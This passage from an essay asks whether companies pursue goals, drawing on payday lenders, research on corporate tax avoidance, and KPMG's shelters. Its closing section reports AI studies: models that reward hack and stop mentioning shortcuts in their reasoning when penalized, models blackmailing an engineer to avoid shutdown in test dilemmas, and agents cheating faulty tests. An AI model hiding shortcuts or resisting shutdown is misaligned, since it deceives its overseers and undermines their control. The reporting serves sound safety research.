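A lender can also look for a more permissive law outside the state. In 1978 the US Supreme Court decided that a bank could charge whatever interest its home state allowed, wherever the customer lived. Payday lenders in states that banned their loans therefore signed up customers for a bank in another state, which was formally the lender. The regulator of federally chartered banks stopped this practice in 2001, but the regulator of state-chartered banks did so only in 2005, so lenders could switch to state-chartered banks in the four years between.

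Some online lenders still work with partner banks. Around Christmas 2024, Ohio's regulator issued guidance on when such companies need a state licence. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) reports that the regulator has since retreated from that position.

Other lenders have worked with Native American tribes, which are largely immune from lawsuits in state courts. The tribe is the lender on paper, while an outside company runs the business and pays the tribe a share of the revenue. Scott Tucker, who built one of the largest of these operations, typically gave the tribes about 1%. Like the banks that sold a small share of their conduits' losses, he changed the legal form of the business but kept nearly all of it. A federal jury convicted him of racketeering and other crimes in 2017.

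A newer dispute concerns apps that advance part of a worker's wages before payday. If the advance is a loan, a worker who takes $100 a week early and pays a $5 fee for instant delivery pays the equivalent of a 261% APR. The companies answer that workers are collecting money they have already earned, and that many of the apps can't sue a worker who doesn't repay. New York's attorney general sued two of the companies, DailyPay and MoneyLion, in April 2025, calling their advances illegal payday loans. The federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed in 2024 to treat most such advances as credit, but in December 2025 it decided that advances meeting certain conditions, including repayment through payroll, were not credit. Most of the apps come from new companies, so even if the advances are payday loans in substance, they are weak evidence that the old lenders adapted.

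## Surveys, campaigns and unclaimed savings: where firms stop short

Ohio's payday lenders applied for new licences before the old ones had expired, but other firms leave savings unclaimed for years. *Long-Run Corporate Tax Avoidance* (Dyreng, Hanlon and Maydew, 2007) compared the cash taxes of 2,077 American companies with their pre-tax profits over periods of up to ten years. About a quarter kept their rate below 20%, but the average was about 30%, not far below the legal federal rate of 35%. If firms simply minimized tax, many more of them would pay very little. A company earning $100 million a year would save more than $100 million over a decade by moving from the average rate to one below 20%.

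Rates have fallen since. *Changes in corporate effective tax rates over the past 25 years* (Dyreng, Hanlon and colleagues, 2017) found a significant decline that was not concentrated in multinationals. *Anticipatory Effects of Corporate Tax Shaming* (Soffe and Incerti, 2026) reports a baseline of about 25% for listed European companies. Property companies had the lowest average of any industry, about 14%.

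To show that a firm stopped short, a researcher needs evidence that it had an option and didn't take it. A high tax rate alone doesn't show this. A retailer with shops in one country has no foreign subsidiary to pay royalties to. Similarly, the banks that never issued trust-preferred securities probably had nothing to gain from them.

### Offers that companies turned down

Graham, Hanlon and colleagues (2014), in *Incentives for Tax Planning and Avoidance*, got that evidence by asking. In 2007 they invited 2,806 companies to take part in a survey, mostly through the Tax Executives Institute, and they analysed the answers of 595 American companies, about three-quarters of them listed. One question was whether the company had ever considered a strategy that an accounting, law or other advisory firm proposed, and then decided against it. Of the 509 that answered, 395 said yes. Those companies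 then rated possible reasons:

| Reason for declining | Rated important or very important |
|---|---|
| The transaction lacked business purpose or economic substance | 86.1% |
| Potential harm to the firm's reputation | 69.5% |
| Risk of detection and challenge by the tax authority | 62.1% |
| Risk of adverse media attention | 57.6% |
| Risk of having to restate the accounts | 54.2% |
| Lower pre-tax profit in the accounts | 43.8% |
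| Tax benefit could not appear in the accounts | 39.2% |

American courts can refuse a tax saving if the transaction has no other purpose. The top reason for rejecting a strategy, that it lacked a business purpose, therefore mostly reflects doubt that the strategy would work, which a firm that cared only about money would share. Concern about reputation, by contrast, suggests that executives gave up savings they might have kept. This concern was greater among retailers and among larger, more profitable and listed companies.

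The listed reasons didn't include fairness. Respondents could write in their own reason, and 44 did. Sixteen of them mentioned fees, administration or staff costs, and two wrote that their company wanted to be a good corporate citizen.

In the survey, 47% of listed companies said top management cared more about the tax rate in their annual report, and 16% said it cared more about the cash saved. Among private companies, 15% chose the reported rate and 52% chose cash. The two goals can conflict. If a company postpones $10 million of tax for five years, it can use the cash in the meantime, but its accounts usually record the future tax as an expense now, so the reported rate doesn't improve. A listed company that turns down this strategy may therefore be pursuing reported profit carefully, even though it looks lazy when judged by cash savings.

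Executives may be more comfortable saying they feared for their reputation than saying they feared getting caught. About three-quarters of the companies invited gave no usable answers, and nobody had to say how much money they had turned down. Graham and colleagues therefore checked the answers against the accounts of the listed companies. Those that rated reputation as important did pay higher cash tax rates over three years, but adding this rating to the statistical model only raised the share of the variation in tax rates it explained from 8.5% to 9.3%, so reputation seems to matter a little.

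### Looking for the punishment

Executives' fears may also be wrong. A tax shelter is, roughly, an arrangement set up mainly to save tax, which the authorities may challenge. Many specialists think shelters in the 1990s saved companies more on average than they cost, even counting the risk of penalties, yet many companies did not use them. Researchers call this the undersheltering puzzle, and bad publicity is one of the usual explanations.

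Hanlon and Slemrod (2007), in *What Does Tax Aggressiveness Signal?*, measured how share prices reacted to news of tax shelters. They found 108 cases between 1990 and 2004 in which the press linked a listed company to a shelter, and compared the company's shares with the market over three days. The shares fell by an average of 0.44% relative to the market, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and by 1.16% in the 70 cases that reached major news outlets. Companies that announce corrections to their past profits lose about 9%, so investors seem to consider shelters a minor offence. Retailers' shares fell further than others, but only eight cases involved retailers.

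Even the 1.16% may have little to do with reputation, since investors also learn from the news that the company could lose the tax saving and owe penalties. To separate reputation from these financial risks, Hanlon and Slemrod looked at three reports by Citizens for Tax Justice, a campaign group, which listed the tax rates of more than 200 large companies without accusing any of them of breaking the law. Share prices didn't react measurably. In the published version (2009), shares fell less after shelter news if the company had not previously looked aggressive about tax, apparently because some investors were pleased to learn that it was trying to reduce its tax.

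Gallemore, Maydew and Thornock (2014), in *The Reputational Costs of Tax Avoidance*, looked for longer-term damage at 118 companies whose use of tax shelters had become public. They found little sign that chief executives, finance directors or auditors left more often, that sales fell, or that the companies had to advertise more. Share prices recovered within a few weeks, and the companies didn't cut back on tax avoidance afterwards.

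Graham and colleagues point out that these studies sample only companies that used shelters, which leaves out companies that avoided them because they would have lost a lot of customers. Those companies may have been right to worry, even though the exposed ones suffered little. The damage may also depend on the public mood. *The Incidence, Valuation, and Management of Tax-Related Reputational Costs*, by Dhaliwal, Goodman and colleagues, reports that during the protests of 2011, companies that avoided more tax got worse press, and shares in companies that avoided less did better.

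### ActionAid and Starbucks

Companies that had something to hide provide a better test. British law has required companies since 2006 to publish the name and location of every subsidiary, but in 2010 about half of the FTSE 100, the largest companies on the London stock exchange, weren't doing so. The maximum initial fine was only £1,000. ActionAid, an anti-poverty charity, wanted the lists to shame companies for using tax havens. It asked the official register to enforce the law and warned the companies of bad publicity, and within two years nearly all complied.

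*Public Pressure and Corporate Tax Behavior* (Dyreng, Hoopes and Wilde, 2014) compared companies that had withheld their lists with those that had already published them. The first group's effective tax rates rose by 3.7 percentage points relative to the second's. Soffe and Incerti give the figure in the published version as about 2.7 points, which would cost a company with £1 billion of profit about £27 million a year. The scrutinized companies also reduced the share of their subsidiaries in havens. Dyreng, Hoopes and Wilde found no effect when they repeated the analysis as if the campaign had happened a year or two earlier, so the rates don't seem to have been rising already.

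This result conflicts with Gallemore and colleagues, who found that companies did not cut back on tax avoidance after exposure. The most likely reason is that the two studies looked at different kinds of company. The British companies had broken a disclosure law, perhaps because they worried about what the lists would reveal, whereas the American companies had chosen tax shelters despite the risk of exposure.

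But a company can close a haven subsidiary without paying more tax. Bilicka and Traini (2026), in *A Leak in Paradise*, studied companies that appeared in leaked offshore files. Afterwards these companies reduced their presence in havens, appointed more directors and paid higher dividends, but their effective tax rates didn't rise. If they had used the havens to save tax, they must have found the saving elsewhere instead of accepting a higher tax bill.

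In 2012, after the British press reported how little tax Starbucks paid in Britain and protesters picketed its coffee shops, the company announced that it would "voluntarily" pay about $16 million extra. No law had changed, so it could apparently have kept the money. The timing suggests that it was trying to placate its customers.

### Public tax reports in the European Union

From 2026, about 6,000 multinationals with revenue above €750 million must publish their profits and taxes for each EU country and for certain tax havens. Tax authorities already receive such figures privately, so the main change is that journalists and campaigners will see them too. After years of deadlock, EU governments unexpectedly agreed on the plan in 2021. Soffe and Incerti asked whether listed companies changed their behaviour in the two years after the agreement, before they had to publish anything.

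On average, the tax rates of companies above the threshold rose by 1 to 2 percentage points relative to smaller ones, and most of those estimates could be due to chance. But rates rose by about 9 points at large energy companies and 7 at large property companies, two industries that the press had been criticizing. After several checks, Soffe and Incerti attribute 5 to 8 points to the coming publicity. They suggest that companies raised their payments beforehand so that the first published figures would look respectable.

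Other tax changes affected these industries at the same time. Governments agreed on the global minimum tax in the same year and with the same revenue threshold, and in 2022 several introduced windfall taxes on energy companies. The energy result holds when the researchers drop the companies they identified as paying windfall taxes, but it shrinks to about 5 points when they add large American companies to the comparison group. They also report that the increase was larger at companies with a published environmental and social rating, which they take as a sign of sensitivity to reputation. Among property companies in the EU and Britain, the increase was 12 points with a rating and 3 without, but both figures have margins of error wide enough that the difference could be due to chance.

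The evidence from banks is more persuasive. The EU exempted them from the new rule because they have published a simpler country breakdown since 2015. Research that Soffe and Incerti cite found that banks' effective tax rates rose by about 3.6 percentage points after the 2015 requirement. The new rule drew campaigners' attention to other industries, and the web address where Transparency International used to track banks' taxes now leads to a gaming site. After this shift, the rates of large banks fell by about 7 to 9 points relative to those of small banks. Banks that serve businesses cut their rates more than those that serve consumers, and the very largest banks, which still attract scrutiny, cut theirs less.

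The minimum tax can't easily explain this, since it applies to banks too and should have pushed their tax rates up. Rising interest rates might explain some of it, if they affected large and small banks differently. But the banks' duty to publish hadn't changed, so the most natural explanation is that fewer people were reading what they published.

Public disclosure has had weaker effects elsewhere. *Public Tax-Return Disclosure* (Hoopes, Robinson and Slemrod, 2018) found that after Australia published figures from company tax returns, private companies paid slightly more tax and listed companies slightly less. Some private companies rearranged their affairs to avoid being included. *Corporate Tax Shaming*, a review by Hanlon, Hoopes and Shackelford (2025), concludes that firms often fear for their reputation and act on that fear, but that there is no strong evidence that customers, investors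 or others punish them.

Both halves of that conclusion can be true. If the fear deters the companies most at risk, nobody has a reason to punish them. Executives may also overestimate the danger, because a hostile front page is easier to imagine than unchanged sales.

### The moral argument

Campaigners argue that companies should pay more tax for the public's sake, not because it is good for business. ActionAid says that tax lost through havens is money that governments can't spend on public services. It accused Barclays, for example, of depriving African schoolchildren through its use of havens, and its supporters posted examples of the vital services that taxes pay for. By this argument, a lawful saving can still be wrong because it harms people who had no part in the decision. The argument is strongest against arrangements that defeat the purpose of a law and weaker against merely having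 an address in a haven. ActionAid's count of haven subsidiaries included those that companies had set up for ordinary business reasons.

The usual reply is that managers look after other people's money. Whirlpool, the appliance maker, had the highest tax rate on the 1984 list published by Citizens for Tax Justice. Its tax counsel, Robert Kenney, was not pleased, and said the company owed it to shareholders to "take legitimate and legal means to keep down taxes". If lawmakers want more money from Whirlpool, they can raise the tax and answer to voters for it.

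That reply doesn't rule out restraint, because shareholders who want the most valuable company don't want a tax saving that drives away customers. Their manager should have made Starbucks' offer if the boycott threatened to cost the company more than $16 million. Campaigners and shareholders therefore often agree on what a company should do when the public is watching, but disagree on what it should do otherwise.

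### Refunds that nobody claims

Companies sometimes don't claim tax savings that no campaigner would object to. For a long time, American law let a company that made a loss either deduct it from earlier years' profits, and get back some of the tax it had paid, or keep it to deduct from future profits. A company that had paid 35% tax on a profit of $20 million and then lost $20 million could claim $7 million immediately. If it instead waited three years for its next profits, the same deduction would be worth about $5.7 million in today's money at an interest rate of 7%, and nothing if the profits never came.

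*The Costs of Corporate Tax Complexity* (Zwick, 2021) examined 1.2 million cases from American corporate tax returns and found that only 37% of eligible firms claimed their refund. In 2008 and 2009, when many companies badly needed cash, firms claimed $68 billion of an available $124 billion, according to the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business. A simple comparison of costs and benefits doesn't explain why so few claimed.

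To test whether the tax preparer made a difference, Zwick studied firms that changed preparers, including some whose old preparer had died or moved away. A preparer's death is unrelated to how much the client wants a refund. Small firms became more likely to claim when a more sophisticated preparer took over, so many of them had probably not known about the refund or how to get it. This supports the Chilean consultant's statement that multinationals had left money on the table. The explanation is different for large firms. An earlier version of Zwick's paper found that a claim could interact with other parts of the tax code and with audits, so some of the refunds that large firms passed up may have been worth less than they appeared.

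### Three explanations of restraint

Reputation, ignorance and morality can all produce a company that pays more tax than it has to, and they have different implications for whether it pursues a goal:

- The company may have a wider goal than low tax. It gives up a saving when the saving would cost more in customers, trouble or standing than it is worth.
- It may want the saving but lack the ability to find it, as a small firm does when its preparer overlooks a refund.
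- It may follow a norm that it doesn't trade against money, and refuse certain arrangements whatever they would save.

Tax rates alone can't distinguish these explanations, but changes in a company's situation could:

| What changes | Wider goal | Limited search | Norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| The public stops paying attention | Takes the saving | No change | Still refuses |
| A good adviser offers the saving | Refuses if the harm outweighs it | Takes the saving | Still refuses |
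| The saving becomes ten times larger | Takes it once it outweighs the harm | Searches harder and may find it | Still refuses |

The European banks come close to the first row, and their falling rates fit the wider goal. Zwick's preparers match the second row, and the small firms' claims fit limited search. Limited search can't explain the refusals in the executive survey, because an adviser had already suggested the idea to those companies.

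A company might protect its reputation only because a good reputation brings in money, or it might value its reputation for its own sake. Research suggests that customers and investors rarely punish companies for paying low taxes. If that is right, a company that kept giving up tax savings to avoid criticism, after years of seeing its rivals go unpunished, would be hard to describe as pursuing profit alone. Alternatively, the person who declines the adviser's offer may be protecting their own reputation rather than the company's.

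Evidence for the norm is scarce, partly because nobody has looked in the right place. Good evidence would be a private company, with no share price or famous brand to protect, confidentially turning down a large and clearly lawful saving. Advisers' files must contain some of these refusals, along with the sums involved, and a leak like the ones from offshore law firms could reveal them. Researchers could then test the norm by checking whether the same clients accepted when the sums were larger.

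The EU's public reports will provide a more accessible test. If energy and property companies raised their rates because campaigners were watching, the rates should fall again once the campaigners move on, as the banks' rates did. Companies that had come to think it right to pay more would keep doing so.

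## Tracing who does the pursuing

Shareholders elect a company's board, the board hires executives, the executives hire a tax director, and the tax director buys outside advice. Any of them might be the one who wants a low tax rate. Researchers can test this by checking what happens to the company's taxes when one of these people is replaced. If the goal was that person's, the company should stop pursuing it after they leave.

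### Executives who change employers

Dyreng, Hanlon and Maydew's *The Effects of Executives on Corporate Tax Avoidance* (2010) tracked 908 executives across companies. It followed the approach of Bertrand and Schoar's *Managing with Style* (2003), which found that individual managers' "style" explained a good deal of how companies invest, borrow and organize themselves.

Suppose one company usually pays a tax rate of 30% and another pays 24%. An executive spends five years at the first, when its rate averages 27%, and then five at the second, when its rate averages 21%. If nothing else about the companies explains the drops, the method attributes a three-point reduction at each company to the executive. Dyreng and colleagues found that moving between the top and bottom quarters of executives was associated with a change of about 11% in the reported tax rate.

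So some of a company's apparent pursuit of low tax may come and go with its executives. This could happen even if the executives all wanted the same thing. In *Managerial Style and Attention*, Dessein and Santos offer a theory in which managers in complex environments divide their limited attention in ways that turn small differences in expertise into large differences in what firms do. Company tax is complex, so two finance directors who want a low rate equally could end up with very different rates. An executive could also change the rate without thinking about tax, for instance by borrowing more.

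The method may be unsound. Jarosiewicz and Ross (2023), in *Revisiting managerial “style”*, repeated Bertrand and Schoar's analysis and got generally weaker results. When they randomly assigned managers to companies where those managers had never worked, the invented careers explained company behaviour about as well as the real ones. One likely reason is that a company's figures drift, so the average differs from one stretch of years to the next, and a model with a separate term for each manager attributes the difference to whoever is assigned to those years. They didn't test tax rates, and until someone does, the 11% is weak evidence of who is pursuing what.

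In *Who really matters in corporate tax?*, Belnap, Hoopes and Wilde (2024) used confidential tax records and found that a company's own executives and accountants explained more of the variation in tax outcomes than outside preparers and accounting firms did. Among the outsiders, the individual preparer mattered much more than the preparer's firm.

*Explaining Corporate Tax Avoidance* (Belnap, Kroeger and Thornock, 2026) compared many kinds of fixed characteristics and found that those of the manager, the firm and the business segment explained the most variation in tax avoidance. *What Makes Companies Dodge Taxes?*, an article from the McCombs School of Business, gives the managers' share as 24%. But that is a share of what the model explains, which can be very little. The paper's online appendix, *Explaining Tax Avoidance*, reports that 31 factors from earlier research together explain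 only about 5% of the variation in cash tax rates and 12% in reported ones. The McCombs article attributes 34% of the differences in cash rates to investment choices, but this is 34% of that 5%, or less than 2% of the total.

### What companies pay tax directors for

A company could keep the same goal as its staff change by writing the goal into the terms of a job. Armstrong, Blouin and Larcker (2012), in *The Incentives for Tax Planning*, looked for such terms in confidential pay records from 423 mostly very large American companies between 2002 and 2006. The average tax director earned about $788,000 a year, of which 59% varied with performance, mostly as shares and options.

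Companies reported lower tax rates in their annual reports when their tax directors earned more or had a larger share of variable pay. Tax directors' pay had no clear relationship with the cash tax rate or with two measures of aggressive tax planning. The pay of chief executives, finance directors and general counsel had no clear relationship with either tax rate. The finding that tax directors' pay was linked to the reported rate but not the cash rate fits the executive survey, in which far more listed companies said their top management cared about the reported rate than about cash saved. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that the reported rate may simply be a better guide to the director's work. The cash rate varies more, partly because it depends on when employees exercise share options and when audits end.

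When a tax director whose bonus depends on lowering the firm's reported tax rate resigns, a successor who signs the same contract has the same reason to lower it. A goal could outlast the person pursuing it in this way, but the study doesn't follow any single post from one holder to the next. It also can't show that the bonus caused the lower rate, since a rate that fell by luck could have raised the bonus.

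Companies want more from their tax executives than low taxes. In a 2004 survey that Armstrong and colleagues cite, 71% of senior tax executives at listed companies said that management judged them on a "lack of surprises". The effective tax rate came second, at 63%.

### Selling shelters by telephone

Outside advisers have goals of their own. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *U.S. Tax Shelter Industry* (2003), a report by the subcommittee's minority staff, describes how the accounting firm KPMG kept an inventory of more than 500 "active tax products" to offer to multiple clients. Its telemarketing centre in Fort Wayne, Indiana, contacted thousands of companies about a single product. None of the transactions the investigators examined began with a client asking for help with a particular piece of business. The investigators thought many buyers would probably not have avoided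 the tax without KPMG's urging.

KPMG also searched for new shelters, developing OPIS to replace FLIP and then BLIPS to replace OPIS. All three produced large paper losses that clients could set against real income. In a BLIPS deal, a bank lent tens of millions of dollars to a shell company but required it to keep 101% of the loan on deposit, so the client risked almost nothing. The IRS found 186 people who had claimed $4.4 billion of losses this way.

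The sequence resembles Yudkowsky's cycle of patches and near neighbours, but the IRS notice against FLIP and OPIS can't have prompted the replacements, because KPMG had stopped selling both shelters by the time the notice was published in August 2001. Armstrong and colleagues mention a better example, in which promoters created "Son of Boss" after the Treasury put an end to a shelter called "Boss".

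The law required promoters to register some tax shelters, but a senior tax professional at KPMG argued in an email against registering the OPIS shelter even if the law applied. He calculated that an average deal brought in $360,000 in fees, against a maximum penalty of $31,000. He was comparing options by their consequences, much as Apple's lawyers did with their questionnaire about islands. The goal was KPMG's fee income, and clients' tax savings were a means to it. KPMG said the shelters were not illegal and that it had stopped offering them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Senate Panel Urges Crackdown on Tax Shelter Abuse*. In 2005 KPMG admitted criminal wrongdoing in an agreement with the Justice Department.

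Most buyers of these products were wealthy individuals, but large companies bought shelters too. GAO's *Tax Shelters* (2005) counted 207 Fortune 500 companies that obtained shelter services from outside firms, 114 of them from accounting firms. From 1998 to 2003, 61 bought from the firm that audited their accounts. GAO warns that the numbers are imprecise, because the IRS didn't know of every shelter and some transactions on its list turned out not to be abusive.

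If many companies bought the same scheme from one adviser, that is weak evidence that any of them went looking for it. But most companies in the executive survey had turned down at least one such offer, so they didn't buy everything advisers proposed.

The accounting scandals of the early 2000s offer some evidence on how far sellers create the demand for tax planning. New rules and public suspicion made companies wary of buying tax advice from their own auditors. *The Changing Role of Auditors in Corporate Tax Planning* (Maydew and Shackelford, 2005) estimates that the tax fees S&P 500 companies paid their auditors fell from about the same as their audit fees in 2001 to a quarter of them in 2004, though part of that drop may reflect rising audit fees. The paper found no general decline in spending on tax services, so companies had evidently taken the work to other advisers. American companies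 therefore seem to have wanted the advice regardless of who sold it, whereas companies in Chile bought more planning after a reform brought consultants in.

### How ideas spread between companies

Companies may also learn from each other through shared directors. Brown and Drake's *Network Ties Among Low-Tax Firms* found that companies with more board ties to low-tax firms had lower cash tax rates. The link was stronger when the two companies were similar, when an executive of one sat on the other's board, and when both used the same local auditor. But companies tend to choose directors from companies like their own, which could produce the same pattern even if no one passed on any ideas.

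The arrival of a director with haven connections is more informative than an existing tie. In *Offshore Expertise for Onshore Companies*, Jiang, Kubick and colleagues (2018) studied American companies with a director connected to a firm in the Bahamas, Bermuda or the Cayman Islands. The presence or arrival of such a director was associated with a tax rate one to three percentage points lower, and companies used significantly more haven subsidiaries after the director arrived.

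Ordinary tax staff also carry tax-planning knowledge between firms. In *Tax Planning Knowledge Diffusion via the Labor Market*, Barrios and Gallemore (2021) used LinkedIn résumés to follow people between the tax departments of large and medium-sized listed companies. According to Chicago Booth, they collected almost 65,000 résumés and focused on almost 4,000 people who had moved. When a company hired someone from a firm with a low long-run tax rate, its cash tax rate fell by about two percentage points. Before the hire, its rate had moved in parallel with other companies' rates. Hiring from firms that did well on other measures, such as return on assets, made no difference to tax.

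The drop was larger when the new employee was senior, when the two companies were in the same sector, and when the hiring company was small or didn't buy tax services from its auditor. These companies probably had the most to learn. Like the small firms that claimed refunds only after changing preparers, they seem to have wanted low tax all along but didn't know how to get it.

A company may decide to cut its tax first and then recruit someone who knows how. This makes it harder for economists to estimate the employee's value, because the effect of the decision is mixed with the effect of the person. But it would be better evidence that companies have goals than the transfer of knowledge is, since the hiring itself would be a step towards a lower rate. A résumé doesn't show whether the decision came before the hiring, but job advertisements and board minutes might.

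### Survival without planning

As the earlier example of ten firms showed, an industry can recover its tax savings without any firm in it adapting. The economist Armen Alchian argued in 1950 that competition favours firms whose methods suit their circumstances, even if they adopted those methods by chance. Ten years after a law closes one tax arrangement, an observer will find mostly companies whose arrangements still work and may conclude that the companies went looking for them.

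Imagine that companies earning 60% of an industry's profit have just lost their tax route and now pay 25%. The others use a route that is still lawful and pay 10%. The industry's average rate is 19%, and five years later it is 13%. That could happen in at least three ways:

| | First group's share of profit | First group's tax rate | Second group's share of profit | Second group's tax rate | Industry's tax rate |
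|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just after the law | 60% | 25% | 40% | 10% | 19% |
| Adjustment only | 60% | 15% | 40% | 10% | 13% |
| Selection only | 20% | 25% | 80% | 10% | 13% |
| Some of each | 40% | 17.5% | 60% | 10% | 13% |

The last three rows have the same industry rate but differ in how a surviving company's rate changed after the law. In the last row, the first group cut its own rate by 7.5 points. Weighted by the group's original 60% share, that cut accounts for 4.5 points of the six-point recovery. The other 1.5 points come from profit moving to the second group, so adjustment accounts for three-quarters of the recovery.

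Several of the earlier studies followed the same companies over time. Foreign-owned companies in China began to bunch at the research threshold after they lost their old tax rates, and Cashland went on lending in Ohio under a different licence. Timing also counts against selection. Apple reorganized before Ireland's new rule applied, and Ohio's lenders applied for other licences months before the cap, so competition could not have weeded out companies for losing savings they still had.

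Selection through tax alone is probably weak. A company that earns $100 million before tax on sales of $1 billion, with a tax rate ten points higher than its rivals', pays an extra $10 million, or 1% of sales. A slightly better product could make up the difference. Selection probably matters more when a rule threatens most of an industry's revenue, as Ohio's interest cap did.

A change within one company rules out selection between companies as the explanation, but not blind trial and error inside the company. A board could keep replacing tax directors until the company's tax rate fell, without understanding why it fell. The best evidence against this is written comparisons of untried routes, like the ones Apple's lawyers asked for. Even if competition long ago favoured companies that set up tax departments, those companies can still be goal-directed now, just as animals pursue food even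 though natural selection explains why they do.

### An agent, or a set of contracts?

One interpretation is that the company is an agent in its own right, because the pattern survives changes of staff and advisers. S&P 500 companies changed their tax advisers and kept spending. KPMG's history also supports this interpretation. Its key technical reviewer resisted approving BLIPS for months, finally wrote that he "would prefer not to be associated with it", and withdrew his objections, after which KPMG sold it. The firm pursued the fees despite the resistance of someone whose job was to stop it. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit defend a general version of this view, in which an organization's procedures can give it aims that aren't simply the sum of its members' aims.

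The other view is that talk of a company's goal is shorthand for what individuals want. In 1976 the economists Michael Jensen and William Meckling described the firm as a legal fiction that serves as a nexus for contracts among individuals. The tax director wants a bonus, KPMG's partners want fees, and shareholders want a return. Shareholders may even have goals that span many companies. The usual account is that each company weighs its own tax saving against the risk of a penalty. Chaim (2023) argues that this account is deficient when the same large institutions own shares in many public companies. If those companies all avoid tax together, a tax agency with limited staff can audit only some of them. There is little research on this, though in the appendix by Belnap, Kroeger and Thornock, companies with more institutional shareholders had only slightly lower reported tax rates.

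The usual argument for the first verdict is that the behavior survives staff changes. But the second verdict predicts this too, because a contract outlasts the person who signed it, and the successor signs another like it. The verdicts differ when contracts reward something that hurts the company, as when paying a tax director for a low reported rate costs the company cash. If people repeatedly noticed and rewrote such terms, under different boards, that would be hard to describe without mentioning a goal that the contracts serve.

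Nobody seems to have collected such cases, and the nearest evidence is mixed. Managers' incentives probably don't explain which banks issued trust-preferred securities, which supports treating the bank as the agent. The evidence on tax directors' pay may count against this. Armstrong and colleagues say their results are consistent with companies giving up cash to improve their accounts, but the results don't show that any company did so.

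In 2017, General Electric took the unusual step of moving its tax department to the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers. If the goal of reducing tax belongs to the company, its tax planning should have carried on much as before. If the goal comes from the staff's contracts, the tax planning should depend on what the new employer rewarded. Comparing General Electric with similar companies could help separate the two explanations, but the company has since split into three, so few years are available for the comparison.

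## Experiments on AI systems whose preferred route is blocked

AI researchers can train a model twice, penalize a shortcut in only one of the runs, and compare the results. Nobody can do a similar experiment on a firm, for example by running General Electric once with its own tax department and once with an accounting firm's.

Language models often write out their reasoning before they answer. During training, developers score a model's attempts at a task and adjust the model to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. If the scoring is flawed, the model can learn to reward hack, for example by writing code that passes a test without doing the job. The developers may then add a penalty for such shortcuts.

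*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a small training run at Google in which a penalty of this kind reached the model's written reasoning by accident. Google didn't use the run for any product. Over the course of training, words connected with cheating became 61% rarer in the reasoning, but solutions that looked like shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. The figures are from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), and Cheng (2026) quotes the passage in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

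If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, then for every 100 shortcuts the model took early in training, 11 of them unmentioned, it would have taken 126 by the end, 46 of them unmentioned. Unmentioned shortcuts would have roughly quadrupled, while mentioned ones would have fallen only from 89 to 80. Much of the 61% drop therefore seems to be a change of wording. German banks showed a similar pattern when they reported lower default probabilities for loans on which they charged more interest.

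Words about cheating stayed about as common throughout a comparable run where the scoring no longer saw the reasoning, so the penalty probably caused the drop. Google cites the episode as a reason not to penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, a study of openly available models, also found that an added penalty can leave cheating in place and make the written reasoning a poor guide to it.

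Training makes whatever scored well more common, so if reasoning that left out the shortcut was not penalized, the model would come to write more of it, whether or not it wanted to hide anything. This resembles Alchian's account of competition between firms more than Apple's lawyers comparing island tax havens.

### Patches that generalize

A penalty can also work on the cases that developers thought of and fail elsewhere. In 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, tested models from several developers in fictional dilemmas, and some blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tried several ways of training this out of an older model, Claude Sonnet 4. They measured how often it misbehaved in three such dilemmas:

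| Extra training | Misbehaviour in the tests |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in similar dilemmas | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with more of the AI's ethical reasons in its answers | About 3% |
| The same, with nearly three times as much text | About 1% |
| Advice to people who face a dilemma themselves | About 1% |

The last method used 1/28 as much text as the one above it, even though advising a person resembles the test much less. The model trained this way also did best on a separate, broader audit of its behaviour. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model, on dilemmas like those in the test. It almost never blackmailed anyone, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

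Kutasov and colleagues warn that training a model on near-copies of a test makes the test less useful without removing much of the underlying problem. Bank supervisors had the same trouble with capital ratios, which a bank could improve by changing its paperwork without becoming much safer.

The misbehaviour rate depended heavily on the quality of the advice. Claude Sonnet 4 had drafted the answers and then rewritten each one to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document that sets out how Claude should act and why. When the researchers left out the rewriting, the misbehaviour rate was 19%. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found in *Model Spec Midtraining* that two models given identical alignment training can end up with different values, depending on which explanatory documents they trained on beforehand. So examples alone don't determine what a model will do in a new case, much as the wording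 of a tax law doesn't determine what a firm will do once an adviser finds a gap.

These results count against the strong version of Yudkowsky's argument, which holds that each patch only leads the system to a similar strategy that isn't blocked. But the developers were changing the model's dispositions rather than adding penalties to a fixed goal, and legislators can't change a company's dispositions.

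### Eurisko and the fuel tenders

Legislators can change only the rules around a firm, and a closer parallel to that dates from 1981, when the computer scientist Douglas Lenat used a program called Eurisko to design a fleet for a naval wargame tournament. The rules required every player to keep a minimum tonnage out of the battle as fuel tenders. Eurisko suggested using warships as the tenders. When a ship at the front took moderate damage, it traded places with a tender at the rear. The rules plainly allowed the swap, but players had used it only in desperation, near the end of a stalemated battle.

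Eurisko's fleet won, and the organizers changed the rules for 1982 so that ships could no longer trade places instantly. According to Lenat, the new rules created more loopholes than they removed. One of them favoured a ship that sank itself when damaged to avoid making the rest of the fleet less agile. Eurisko won again.

This is a cleaner perturbation test than most of the corporate ones, because the goal stayed the same and the organizers blocked a specific route to it. It is less clear whether the goal was Eurisko's or Lenat's. Lenat ran the program, threw out its bad ideas and entered the fleets, and he gave himself about 60% of the credit for the first win. Without him, Eurisko would not have detected that the rules had changed.

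### Cheating that spreads

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave AI agents programming problems with a faulty test that correct code always failed. An agent could submit correct code anyway, report the fault, or cheat, against its instructions, by writing code that passed the test.

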